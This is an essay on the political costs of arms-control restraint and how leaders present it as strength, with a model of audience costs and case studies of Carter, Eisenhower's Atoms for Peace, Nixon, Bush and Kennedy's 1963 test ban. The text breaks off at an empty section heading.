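# Presenting restraint as strength: leaders' rhetoric on arms control and AI

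## Why restraint toward a rival costs a leader at home

Leaders who hold back in a contest with a rival state often describe the decision as strength, largely because opponents at home can call almost any limit a surrender. A president who signs a limit on weapons may tell voters that the country is far enough ahead to accept it, that it serves the country's own interest, or that the weapons were a waste of money anyway. The best-documented examples come from Cold War nuclear arms control, and the same language now appears in speeches about artificial intelligence (AI).

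President Jimmy Carter faced that charge in 1977, when he cancelled the B-1 bomber. The US Air Force had wanted 244 of them to replace its ageing B-52s. Carter had called the plane wasteful during his election campaign, and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the B1 Bomber* reported on the evening of the decision that he now argued there were cheaper ways to do the job. "They're breaking out the vodka and caviar in Moscow," said Robert Dornan, a conservative Republican congressman from California. TIME's *Carter's Big Decision* quoted him alongside the Republican national chairman, who called the decision "a tragic error". Yet the same article pointed out that Carter was now relying much more on the cruise missile, the American weapon that worried the Soviets most.

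### Restraint, concession and framing

A state shows restraint when it forgoes, or agrees to limit, something it could do to gain on a rival. A concession is restraint that gives the rival something it wants and that the state would not otherwise have given. Cancelling the B-1 was restraint, at least on bombers. It is doubtful that it was a concession, since Carter had objected to the plane's cost before he took office and instead backed a weapon that Moscow liked even less.

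Framing is how a leader describes an act. Carter framed his B-1 decision as thrift, and Dornan offered a competing description of it. The domestic cost of a concession is what a leader loses at home over it, whether public approval, votes in the legislature, or whatever it takes to win over opponents. When the leader gives those opponents something, such as a new weapons programme, in return for accepting an agreement, political scientists call it a side payment. In nearly every case, including the B-1, voters and legislators react to the concession they believe they see, so a leader can lose support over a concession that was never made, or keep it after making a real one.

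*To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien's 2025 article on how rival states make peace, defines hawks as leaders who favour coercive or confrontational strategies and doves as those who favour cooperation and compromise. The labels refer to a leader's known preference, so a hawk who signs a treaty is still a hawk.

### Voters cannot check whether the deal is wise

A leader has specialist advisers and secret intelligence about the rival, while voters have to rely on the leader's word. Goldfien explains that when a dove announces an agreement, the public cannot tell whether conditions favour a deal or whether the dove would have wanted one regardless.

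A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can hurt. Suppose voters think a deal with the rival would be wise in half of all situations, and they expect a dove to sign every wise deal and half of the unwise ones. When the dove announces a deal, the chance that it is wise is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, which leaves a one in three chance that the country has given something away for nothing. If voters believe the dove would sign any deal, the chance that it is wise drops to one half, the same as before the announcement.

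Rhetoric alone does little to repair this, because any leader can use it. Leaders who sign out of prudence and leaders who sign out of weakness will both say that the country is strong enough to accept the deal. Voters will be persuaded only if they have some reason to think that a weak leader would not or could not have said the same. A hawk's record is one such reason, since voters do not expect a hawk to sign bad deals. In the research that Goldfien surveys, leaders whom the public sees as cooperating too much with a rival can expect punishment. Dovish leaders seem to know this, and may wait to open talks until they are comfortably ahead in the polls.

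All of this assumes that voters can remove the leader. In many autocracies, that power belongs to senior insiders. They are experienced in foreign affairs, and the ruler may depend on them for information, so they can judge a deal without relying on the ruler's reputation. Where nobody can hold the ruler to account, it hardly matters whether the public finds the deal convincing. Goldfien concludes that doves have more room to act in such states than in democracies. For China, then, the views of colleagues in the leadership are a better measure of the political damage from a concession than approval ratings, though outsiders rarely see those views.

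### Voters may also punish inconsistency

A leader who has talked tough also risks losing public support by backing down from a threat or commitment. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, called this loss "audience costs". He modelled a crisis between two states as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The leader who backs down suffers audience costs that grow as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon was interested in how these costs could help a leader abroad. If voters will punish a bluff, a leader is less likely to bluff in public, so the rival has more reason to believe a public threat. For that reason, he expected democracies to be better than autocracies at sending such signals.

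Seen from the side of a leader who wants to hold back, the same mechanism is a bill. Fearon separated two parts of it, a distinction that Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, stress in their critique of his theory. One part is the price of conceding the issue itself, which is the same whenever the leader concedes. The other is whatever the crisis has added since. Leaving out the physical costs and the risk of accidental war, the domestic price of backing down at time *t* can be written as

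P(*t*) = *c* + *a*(*t*),

where *c* is the price of the concession and *a*(*t*) is the audience cost, which starts at zero and rises with every public threat. A president who agrees to limit missiles has usually threatened nobody and pays mainly *c*. The second term comes in when the same president has promised to build those missiles, or to win the race. And silence does not bring *c* down to zero. Snyder and Borghard recall a remark by the strategist Thomas Schelling about the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other: anyone who publicly declines an invitation to play has already played.

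The first direct evidence on the size of the audience cost came from survey experiments by Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Levy, McKoy and colleagues later used the same method in *Backing Out or Backing In?* In the summer of 2014, they gave 2,226 Americans a short story about a country that invades its neighbour. Among respondents who read that the president promised to stay out and did so, 51% approved of the president. Approval was 29% among those who read that the president threatened to send troops and then did not. The president sent no troops in either version, so the 22-point gap has to come from what the president said beforehand. Tomz had found a gap of 16 points.

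The study also tested the reverse case, in which the president promised to stay out and then went in. Here 41% approved, compared with 53% when the president threatened force and used it, so breaking the promise of restraint lowered approval by 12 points. This bears on arms control because a leader who has announced a limit also loses some approval by abandoning it.

The standard experiment compares a president who threatens force and then retreats with one who stays out. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) showed that this comparison mixes two effects, because the first president has both broken his word and threatened a war. Some respondents may dislike the threat itself, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost, and they designed an experiment to separate it from the cost of inconsistency. They concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people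 care about inconsistency, and that the pattern varies considerably with the leader's constituency. A leader whose supporters dislike threats may lose their support by making the threat, even before retreating.

The figures from Levy and colleagues give a feel for the decomposition. Assume, for the sake of argument, that voters dislike both kinds of broken word equally and that a threat costs the same number of points whatever follows it. The 22-point gap is then inconsistency plus belligerence. The 12-point gap is inconsistency minus belligerence, because there it was the consistent president who made the threat. Solving the two equations gives 17 points for inconsistency and 5 for belligerence. This is arithmetic on an assumption and nothing more. Levy and colleagues suggest other reasons for the difference, among them that respondents more readily supposed the president had learned something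 new when he went in than when he pulled out. (What a leader says to justify the change matters too, and experiments on that come later.)

Surveys also cannot show whether these effects occur in real politics. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in seven democracies from Brazil to Japan and found broadly similar results. The effect is therefore probably not peculiar to Americans, but the leaders in these experiments were still hypothetical. When Snyder and Borghard studied crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, they found hardly any evidence that leaders were punished simply for making empty threats. Leaders mostly kept their threats vague enough to back out of. The public cared more about the substance of the policy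 than about whether leaders did what they had said, and in no case did a dovish public punish a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few audience costs they found were secondary and arose where the public was already hawkish.

Researchers disagree even about what the experiments measure. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, disputes the evidence that voters punish empty threats because they fear for the nation's reputation.

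The term *c* therefore seems to matter more for leaders who practise restraint. If voters mind most about what the country gave up, leaders have to frame restraint in a way that changes how voters see that concession, more than they have to explain away an old promise.

### Where the cost can be seen

Approval ratings, the most obvious measure of how restraint hurts a leader, can mislead. Three years after Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, the decision was a symbol of presidential weakness in his re-election campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers*. By then Americans had also watched the fall of the Shah of Iran, the hostage crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so nobody can say how many votes he lost because of the cancellation alone. A poll taken in the week of the announcement would have missed the later damage.

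Votes in the legislature are firmer evidence, because each has a date and a count. Two days before Carter's announcement, the House of Representatives had refused, by 243 to 178, to strike out the money for five B-1s, so he was acting against a recorded majority. A treaty vote is a clearer measure still, because the US Senate must approve the treaty by two thirds. That threshold also lets a minority of senators demand concessions in return for their votes, and those concessions are the third measure. If a treaty passes easily after the president has promised the military a new missile, the margin understates how much the president conceded.

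By comparison, insults are weak evidence that a leader has lost support, because they may come from people who never supported the leader. When Ronald Reagan agreed with the Soviet Union in 1987 to abolish a whole class of missiles, the conservative activist Howard Phillips called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*. But Phillips had long been one of Reagan's severest critics, the paper noted in *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement*, and Phillips's ally Richard Viguerie had backed two other Republicans for the 1980 nomination.

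A good result does not prove that the words worked. The president may have waited for a moment of high popularity, as doves are said to do. The public may have wanted the agreement all along, or a side payment may have won the votes that the speech did not. Selection is also a problem. Levy and colleagues point out that leaders who foresee a large audience cost avoid making the threat, so large costs rarely show up in the record. The same should hold for concessions. Leaders mostly avoid concessions they expect to ruin them, so the recorded cases are disproportionately those in which the political damage was bearable. Crediting the framing would require comparing how similar audiences respond to the same concession described in two ways. Experiments can make that comparison, but the historical record almost never allows it, so a verdict on a historical case has to rest on narrower questions.

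### Three questions and four verdicts

A leader who gives up a weapon that was obsolete, or that the government had already decided against, has made no concession, however generous the speech. Evidence of what the state would have done anyway is in budgets, military plans and internal memoranda from before the negotiation.

The public can accept a leader's concession only if it knows about it. If the concession is secret, calm at home shows only that the secret was kept.

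If a concession was both real and visible, the leader's framing of it can be judged by whether support, votes or what opponents demanded in return changed. If opponents came round after receiving something, the leader won their support by giving up something else. If support held up without such a trade, and there is some sign that the framing contributed, then the framing reduced the political damage. If the leader lost support anyway, the framing failed.

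An invented case shows how the verdicts differ. A president agrees with a rival to retire twenty submarines and tells the country, "Our fleet is so superior that we do not need them." The legislature approves, and the president's popularity does not fall. Every row below has the same speech and result.

| What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The navy had already scheduled all twenty for scrapping that year | No concession made |
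| The submarines were modern; the public heard of five, and a secret letter covered the other fifteen | Concession hidden |
| The public knew of all twenty; hawkish legislators voted yes after the president promised them a new class of destroyer | Cost paid in another form |
| The public knew of all twenty and nobody received anything; in a poll, 60% of those who read the president's reason approved, against 45% of those who read only the terms | Cost lowered |

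Real cases are usually mixed. Only eight of the twenty submarines might have been due for scrapping, and the destroyers might have won over six senators while the speech won over the voters. Each verdict then applies to only part of the case. The order of the questions still matters, because we can learn little from a poll about the speech until we know how many of the submarines were due for scrapping anyway.

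## Giving up what costs little: Eisenhower in 1953, Nixon in 1969, Bush in 1991

Before writing a speech, a leader who expects criticism for restraint can look for a concession that hurts the rival more than the leader's own country, or hardly hurts the country at all. The leader can then call the offer generous, or simply sensible, and opponents at home have trouble naming what the country has lost.

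When both sides contribute, a country that is far ahead can give up more than its rival and still lose a smaller share of what it has. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an exchange in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. A leader can also discard a weapon the armed forces don't need, without first asking the rival for anything. Richard Nixon did this with biological weapons in 1969, and George H. W. Bush did it with short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Eisenhower's proposal deserves the most attention because he and his advisers wrote down what they expected to gain from it.

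### From Operation Candor to the United Nations

Atoms for Peace grew out of a plan to make Americans moderately afraid. In January 1953 a panel under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer reported that the Soviet Union would probably one day have enough bombs to destroy the United States, however many more the Americans built. *Candor And Korea*, a chapter that draws on the historian Ira Chernus's research, recounts how the panel urged the government to be more open about this. The panel thought the public was complacent rather than hysterical. It also expected openness to give the government more freedom, since people who understood the danger would more readily accept policy changes and higher taxes.

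Eisenhower's National Security Council assigned Operation Candor to C. D. Jackson, a former magazine publisher who advised the president on psychological warfare. The campaign was to end in a presidential speech or a series of them. A committee of the council wanted the government to present atomic weapons as different from other weapons only in degree, and in March Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on using them had to end. The president's chief of staff described the project as "fiber-toughening for the long pull". Nobody intended it to produce a disarmament proposal, and the administration had decided against any serious initiative on disarmament.

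Jackson and others found the drafts too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them, according to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes on early attempts at nuclear control. Then, in August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb with about twenty times the yield of its first. That same month, Eisenhower thought of creating an international bank of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs. Both powers would contribute material to it, and other countries would draw on it for civilian uses.

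Eisenhower asked Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, how to keep the deposits from going back into weapons. Strauss suggested diluting the material in liquid, so that a thief would need a supertanker's load to make one bomb. Jackson and Strauss worked on the plan at breakfast meetings, which is how Wheaties became associated with it, according to the History News Network's *What Has Wheaties*.

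*A Thousand Years into One*, a chapter on the origins of the peaceful atom, traces the germ of Eisenhower's idea to Democrats who called for a global atomic Marshall Plan soon after President Truman announced that he would pursue the hydrogen bomb. In this account, politicians promised peaceful uses to soften the political effect of large steps in weapons development. Eisenhower's speech fits this pattern. The United States had exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, a few days before he won the presidency, and was building up its arsenal when he spoke.

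### Strength first, then danger, then the offer

Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He had come from a conference in Bermuda, where Winston Churchill had raised concerns about the speech, according to the Eisenhower Foundation.

After the courtesies, Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) begins with American nuclear power. The country had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945. Its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and its stockpile had many times the explosive force of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. A single air group could hit one target with more destructive power than all the bombs that fell on Britain in that war. He added that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American services, which was close to what the planners of Operation Candor had wanted the public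 to believe.

He then explained why this was not enough. The Soviet Union also knew how to make atomic weapons, and had tested at least one device involving thermonuclear reactions. America still had "a great quantitative advantage", but even a vast superiority in weapons could not by itself prevent damage from a surprise attack, and no amount of spending on defences could guarantee any city's safety. The United States would respond swiftly and resolutely to an attack. But Eisenhower said that stopping there would mean accepting that the two nuclear powers must "eye each other indefinitely across a trembling world".

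Eisenhower made his proposal only in the last third of the speech. The governments "principally involved" would jointly contribute uranium and fissile material to an international atomic energy agency, "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence". The agency would store the material and allot it to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. He conceded that the first contributions would be small, but said work could start without the suspicions that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection. He said he would put such a plan to Congress "with every expectation of approval".

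Eisenhower spent several minutes on the size of the arsenal before making his offer, which protected him at home from the charge that he was acting out of fear. The passage on danger gave a strong country a reason to bargain, and after it he could present the contribution as generous, with the contributing powers "dedicating some of their strength" to human needs. The claim that America can safely talk to China about AI because it leads follows the same order. Kennerly, in *Lesson Plans for Secondary Educators*, also reads the opening as an implicit warning to Moscow, in a speech that used the word "peace" 24 times and that Eisenhower had edited himself to put more weight on hope.

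Eisenhower's reputation mattered too. Oliva (2017), in *The oratory of Dwight D. Eisenhower*, describes how thoroughly his wartime command had established his credibility before he entered politics. Eisenhower drew on it at the UN, where he said that, having spent so much of his life as a soldier, he would have preferred never to use the language of atomic warfare. A president without that record might have met more suspicion with the same speech.

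### The arithmetic in the diary

Two days later, Eisenhower wrote down his reasons for the speech in his diary (*Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower (10 December 1953)*). He thought the United States could give two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

Some algebra shows why. Let *A* be the American stock and *S* the Soviet one, both measured in bombs' worth of material. The Soviets give *g* and the Americans give *k* times as much. The American lead, as a ratio, grows if

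(*A* − *kg*) / (*S* − *g*) > *A* / *S*,

which simplifies to *k* < *A*/*S*. A country with ten times its rival's stock can therefore give anything up to ten times as much before its ratio starts to fall. The figures below are illustrative and assume stocks of 1,000 and 100, with a Soviet gift of 20.

| American gift | American stock left | Soviet stock left | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gifts | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 | 900 |
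| 20 (equal) | 980 | 80 | 12.25 to 1 | 900 |
| 60 (three times) | 940 | 80 | 11.75 to 1 | 860 |
| 200 (ten times) | 800 | 80 | 10 to 1 | 720 |

If the American gift is three times the Soviet one, the ratio improves but the gap shrinks by 40 bombs. A hostile senator could have used the same table to say that the president had given away three bombs for every one the Soviets gave up.

Eisenhower had a reason to care less about the gap. American planners feared a "knockout blow", an attack that would destroy the country's 100 largest cities and with them its power to fight a long war. NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper, had estimated that this would take 200 bombs, assuming half reached their targets. On this view, the date when the Soviet stock reached 200 bombs mattered more than the gap, and the pool could delay that date.

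Suppose again, for illustration, that the Soviets had 100 bombs and made 50 a year. They would reach a threshold of 200 in two years. If they contributed 20 bombs' worth of material a year to the bank, they would take three years and four months. The Oppenheimer panel thought that with better air defences the threshold might lie anywhere between 600 bombs and 15,000. At 600, the same contributions would lengthen the time needed from ten years to nearly seventeen. But Eisenhower had told the General Assembly to expect small contributions. Two bombs' worth a year would delay the Soviets in reaching 200 by about a month.

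Strauss saw another weakness. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* relates that he warned the president the bank would not delay the knockout blow by much once the Soviets had true hydrogen bombs, because a given number of high-yield weapons would then need only a fraction of the material. If a new design halved the material per bomb, the 80 bombs' worth left to the Soviets in the table would make 160, and the 20 they had handed over would hardly matter.

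Eisenhower went ahead anyway, and the plan had advantages even without Soviet consent. It would appeal to poorer countries so strongly that staying out would hurt Moscow politically. It also avoided intrusive inspection, which had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, the American scheme of 1946 for international control of the atom. Eisenhower and his staff called the plan "Baruch by the backdoor".

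Eisenhower offered foreign governments electricity in his General Assembly speech. He gave them the premise of this calculation, America's great quantitative advantage, but not the conclusion, and he left the ratio of contributions to private talks. The administration later explained the American advantage to legislators who might have objected. In 1956 Dulles told Congress that the main attraction of Atoms for Peace, combined with a proposed halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, was that the two would keep the Soviets from ever holding a stock large enough for a completely devastating attack. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs agreed.

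### Applause, and a reply from Moscow

The delegates in New York, including the Soviet ones, applauded at length. Opinion in Washington also seems to have been favorable. At the end of December, Jackson proposed in *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President* that members of the joint congressional committee should "restate their enthusiastic approval", so they had presumably expressed it already.

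Jackson complained in the same letter that American newspapers had completely overlooked the first of Eisenhower's two proposals, which was to sit down privately and look for a solution to the arms race, and had written about the pool of atomic material instead. This helped a president worried about looking weak, because talks on limiting American weapons would have been much easier to attack than a pool meant to help farmers and hospitals.

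Officials also worked to keep the coverage favourable. Jackson suggested a half-hour television talk, a friendly speech by a non-American UN diplomat, and a leak about the task force working on the details. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* describes the government's February 1954 working draft of a promotion campaign at home and abroad. Favourable coverage that a government helped to arrange is weak evidence that the argument convinced the public. At this stage nobody had voted on anything or asked for anything in return, so the usual evidence of what a leader lost or gave up at home is missing.

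Moscow replied before the end of the year that it was willing to talk, but it tied the pool to its older demand for an unconditional ban on atomic and hydrogen weapons, which it had repeated at the UN in September, according to an American chronology made available by ICAAD, an advocacy organisation. Jackson claimed to have expected exactly this. He wrote that it was about the only line the Soviets could take short of admitting that they had been "hopelessly trapped". He worried that their reply had left the last impression on the public on both sides of the Atlantic, and that it made Eisenhower's feasible offer look like "small potatoes" beside a plan for global disarmament.

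The Soviets had a point, and they made a better one when private talks began in March 1954. They observed that power reactors produce plutonium, and asked how Washington could hope to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by helping other countries build reactors. Eisenhower and Strauss had worked out how to protect the material in the bank but had not considered the plutonium that the power plants would produce.

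### A weapon, or a trap for its author

Historians have argued for decades about why Eisenhower gave speeches like this one. Martin Medhurst, whose work Oliva summarises, sees him as a master of rhetoric who used it as a Cold War weapon to change what audiences at home and abroad believed and did. On that reading, the offer served its purpose whether or not anyone accepted it, because it made the United States look like the reasonable party and put the burden of refusal on Moscow.

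Ira Chernus agrees that Eisenhower was waging the Cold War but doubts that he controlled the results. According to the publisher's description of Chernus's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, the president's rhetoric trapped him in a policy position he had not meant to take. In a later book, Chernus argues that Eisenhower never wanted a real rapprochement, only to manage threats indefinitely, and that both the goal and the language were self-defeating. Oliva, who sides with Chernus and another critic, Chris Tudda, argues that Eisenhower had to attack the enemy in words to keep the country united behind him. On this view, the attacks hardened the public's hostility and made the Soviet Union less secure, which put the peace he talked about further out of reach.

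Jackson's letter supports both readings. Its talk of a trap, and of having led the Soviets "along the line anticipated by us", is what one would expect if the proposal was meant to put them at a disadvantage. But most of the letter concerns a quarrel in Washington over what the president had promised. Robert Bowie of the State Department argued that the speech committed the United States to work out atomic disarmament with the Soviets without waiting for an agreement on conventional weapons. Frank Nash of the Defense Department answered that this would be "defense suicide". Without atomic weapons, the United States would be left with inferior conventional arms and manpower, and the Pentagon was then reorganising its plans around atomic weapons.

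Jackson tried to calm them. He said it was ridiculous to build a whole disarmament policy on one phrase, and that the president had never thought of interfering with the planned build-up of American atomic forces, whatever talks took place. Everyone accepted this for the moment, but Jackson told Eisenhower that the disagreement ran very deep and that only the president could settle it. On 31 December Eisenhower approved an immediate start on Jackson's recommendations. He also asked for more study of American atomic strategy, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*.

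Three weeks after the speech, senior officials could not agree on whether it had offered disarmament. Chernus describes this problem, which can arise whenever a leader makes a small proposal sound like a large one, because allies, rivals or the leader's own diplomats may take the large one seriously. Eisenhower escaped it in the short run because the build-up continued and Moscow did not press him to choose. Medhurst's reading therefore fits the events of 1953 and early 1954 better, but Chernus's becomes more convincing over the next three years, when the administration had to turn the speech into an institution.

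### The agency arrives and the stockpile grows

To win the Soviets over, the United States proposed a large conference on peaceful atomic technology, which met in Geneva in 1955. The Americans displayed a small research reactor, and the French outdid them by explaining all they knew about extracting plutonium from spent fuel. According to an American government paper in the ICAAD collection, the conference was very successful, but the hopes of December 1953 had not come true because the Soviet Union had not taken up the part of the plan meant to moderate the arms race.

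The same problem arose in the following year's talks on founding the agency. James Wadsworth, the American negotiator, proposed that countries receiving help with power reactors should hand their spent fuel, with the plutonium in it, to the agency for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, the talks stalled, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* gives several reasons for this. Eisenhower doubted that economical nuclear power would arrive within a decade, and his officials were thinking more about a Soviet knockout blow than about new nuclear states. But he had also just proposed a halt to the production of fissile material, with the agency as a possible future inspector, and that proposal would have looked empty without an agency. He had publicly committed himself to creating it, and the other countries in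 the talks could use this against him.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. It never became the bank of bomb material that Eisenhower had described, and its lasting work has been inspection and technical help. The lecture notes list nine countries, including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, whose weapons efforts benefited from the exchange of nuclear technology that followed. Some historians deny that the administration was careless about this. If the notes are even partly right, the offer did have a drawback, but it emerged years later and gave no advantage to either the Soviet Union or Eisenhower's critics in Congress.

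Meanwhile the US arsenal grew to nearly five times its size, from 1,169 warheads in 1953 to 5,543 in 1957, according to the government's declassified count. In a 1956 speech, archived by the American Presidency Project, Eisenhower blamed the lack of an agreement on Soviet refusal to accept safeguards and told Americans that their government "has kept enlarging its stockpile of nuclear weapons". Kennerly suggests that Eisenhower's emphasis on peace may have drawn attention away from the build-up, which is possible even though he acknowledged it publicly.

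The United States gave up nothing on weapons that the Soviets wanted, though it did share technology it might otherwise have kept, and the Soviets learned something at Geneva. The pool would have required some restraint if both powers had contributed to it on a large scale, but they did not. Jackson's private assurance, within weeks of the speech, shows that the government meant to continue the build-up however Moscow responded. The calm at home is therefore very weak evidence of the power of Eisenhower's words.

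According to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*, leaders on both sides made disarmament offers in these years but never let diplomacy override their military posture, and American support for a halt to fissile material production rose and fell with estimates of the balance in that material. When Eisenhower decided in 1960 to propose a halt, he met powerful opposition at home. He was still speaking of peace, but the halt would have stopped something the military wanted to continue.

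### Nixon gives up germs

Nixon's decision had more substance. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as immunisation. He said such weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

The private reasons were more calculating. Germs act slowly and drift with the weather, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled the president saying that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear bombs. The public reasons were compatible with the private ones but left out how little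 a nuclear power needed biological weapons. Trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that these weapons could infect people over very large areas, which made them more valuable to a country without nuclear weapons than to one with thousands.

Most of the reaction at home was favourable, and recent events had made the decision easier to accept. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah after an army nerve gas test, and in the month of Nixon's announcement a new law restricted the testing and transport of chemical and biological weapons. Congress was already moving in Nixon's direction, whereas Carter defied a recent House vote when he cancelled the B-1.

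Much of the criticism concerned what Nixon had kept. His administration maintained that tear gas and herbicides, which American troops were using in Vietnam, fell outside the international ban on chemical warfare. Giving up anthrax had caused little argument, but the dispute over these chemicals occupied the Senate and two administrations for five years and helped to delay the Senate's approval of the ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, until the end of 1974.

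The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. If Americans had known this, Nixon's decision to renounce these weapons might have become as useful to his opponents as the cancellation of the B-1 bomber was to Carter's. The quiet reception in 1969 reflected what people then believed about both the Soviet Union and biological weapons.

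### Bush brings the short-range weapons home

Bush gave up far more. In a televised address on 27 September 1991, he announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, which were artillery shells and missile warheads. The navy would also take its tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October.

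The land-based weapons had been there to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and Bush told viewers that such an invasion was no longer a realistic threat. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved that July. East Germany, where many of the shells would have landed, was now part of a NATO country. Bush had cancelled the successor to the army's short-range missile in 1990, so part of this force was already headed for retirement before the speech. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, he also wanted the Soviet Union to gather in its own short-range warheads while someone there still controlled them. An American withdrawal was the quickest way to get that, since a treaty would have taken years to negotiate.

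Bush's 1991 initiative came much closer to a concession than anything in Atoms for Peace, because Moscow had long wanted American nuclear weapons out of Europe. Yet leaders of both parties welcomed it. Some Democrats complained that Bush had not gone far enough, because he was still asking for money for the B-2 bomber and missile defence. He had also acted on his own authority, as Nixon had in 1969, so no group of senators could hold out for something in return.

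The wording may have contributed to this easy reception, but nobody seems to have tested the speeches on comparable audiences. Each president presented his decision as prudence from a position of strength, but trouble still arose where what was to be given up had more military value, as with the herbicides in 1969 and the production halt in 1960. John F. Kennedy's 1963 promise not to be the first to resume atmospheric nuclear tests is also a harder case, because many in the armed forces still wanted those tests.

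Giving up a weapon of little value can still hurt a leader politically if influential people think the weapon matters. Carter may well have been right that the country could do without the B-1, but the air force and its allies in Congress disagreed and were ready to tell the public that he had given away something important. When Bush gave up nuclear artillery shells in September 1991, very few Americans, military or civilian, were prepared to argue for firing them into Germany.

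## Kennedy in 1963: the case made to the public and the price paid in the Senate

A leader can defend an agreement that gives up something people at home value by arguing that they have been measuring the national interest wrongly, without changing the agreement's terms. President John F. Kennedy did this in 1963 for a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. When critics asked what American weapons designers would lose if they could no longer test in the open air, he responded by asking what the country would lose if both sides went on testing.

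The difference fits in a line of algebra. Suppose the United States gains *g* from its own further tests, loses *r* from the other side's tests, and loses *h* from the harm that testing does to everyone, such as radioactive fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. A critic who looks only at the American programme sees a treaty that costs *g*. On Kennedy's comparison the treaty is worth having if

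*r* + *h* > *g*.

This argument doesn't require goodwill toward the Soviet Union. A country that is ahead may even find the condition easier to meet, because its own next test adds little while the rival's next test may close the gap. But the rival must actually stop testing. If the Soviets could keep testing in secret, the Americans would give up *g* and still suffer *r*, and much of the debate over the treaty was about that possibility.

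Eisenhower never had to put his proposed atomic pool to a vote because the Soviets did not take it up, but Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the test ban treaty.

### A cold warrior asks for a test ban

Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. Bostdorff and Ferris (2014), in *John F. Kennedy at American University*, argue that his anticommunist speeches since then had left him little room to compromise. Yet he had supported a test ban since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Goodby, in a history of the government's arms control agency, writes that by April 1961 Kennedy had decided to continue Eisenhower's effort to negotiate a total ban. The two powers had been observing an informal moratorium on testing since November 1958. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban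 Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that both Eisenhower and Kennedy faced pressure to end it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States did the same within weeks.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 improved Kennedy's position. Most Americans believed that he had made the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, back down without a concession, because the trade of American missiles in Turkey was still secret. The crisis also frightened people, and their fear grew after Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, disclosed in March 1963 how close nuclear war had been. Kennedy himself was worried that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech* quotes his warning to reporters that month that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, instead of four.

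Fear did not always build support for a treaty. A month after the Cuban missile crisis, the conservative columnist William F. Buckley wrote that a whole civilisation should be prepared to die for a just cause. Bostdorff and Ferris call this "prophetic dualism", a way of arguing that casts one side as acting for God and the other against him, so that only total victory can end the conflict. In March 1963 Thomas Dodd, a senator from Kennedy's own party, said that concessions on a test ban would strengthen the enemy and invite the country's destruction. On the other side of the debate, tens of thousands of women had demonstrated in November 1961, after scientists found radioactive strontium in breast milk.

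Dodd's position was less rigid than it sounded. On 27 May he and Hubert Humphrey, a leading liberal Democrat, introduced a resolution supporting a on tests in the atmosphere and under water, and 32 other senators joined them. A third of the Senate had therefore publicly backed something close to the eventual treaty two weeks before Kennedy's best-known speech about it.

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace campaigner, had urged Kennedy to give such a speech, and the speechwriter Ted Sorensen drew on a draft by Cousins. Kennedy and Sorensen consulted only a few advisers, swore them to secrecy, and kept the text from the rest of the government until two days before delivery. Sorensen later explained that the Defense and State Departments would have insisted on the usual threats, boasts about stockpiles and lectures on Soviet treachery. Secrecy let Kennedy write the speech without bargaining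 with the military, though he later had to bargain with them over the treaty.

### From peace in general to a treaty in particular

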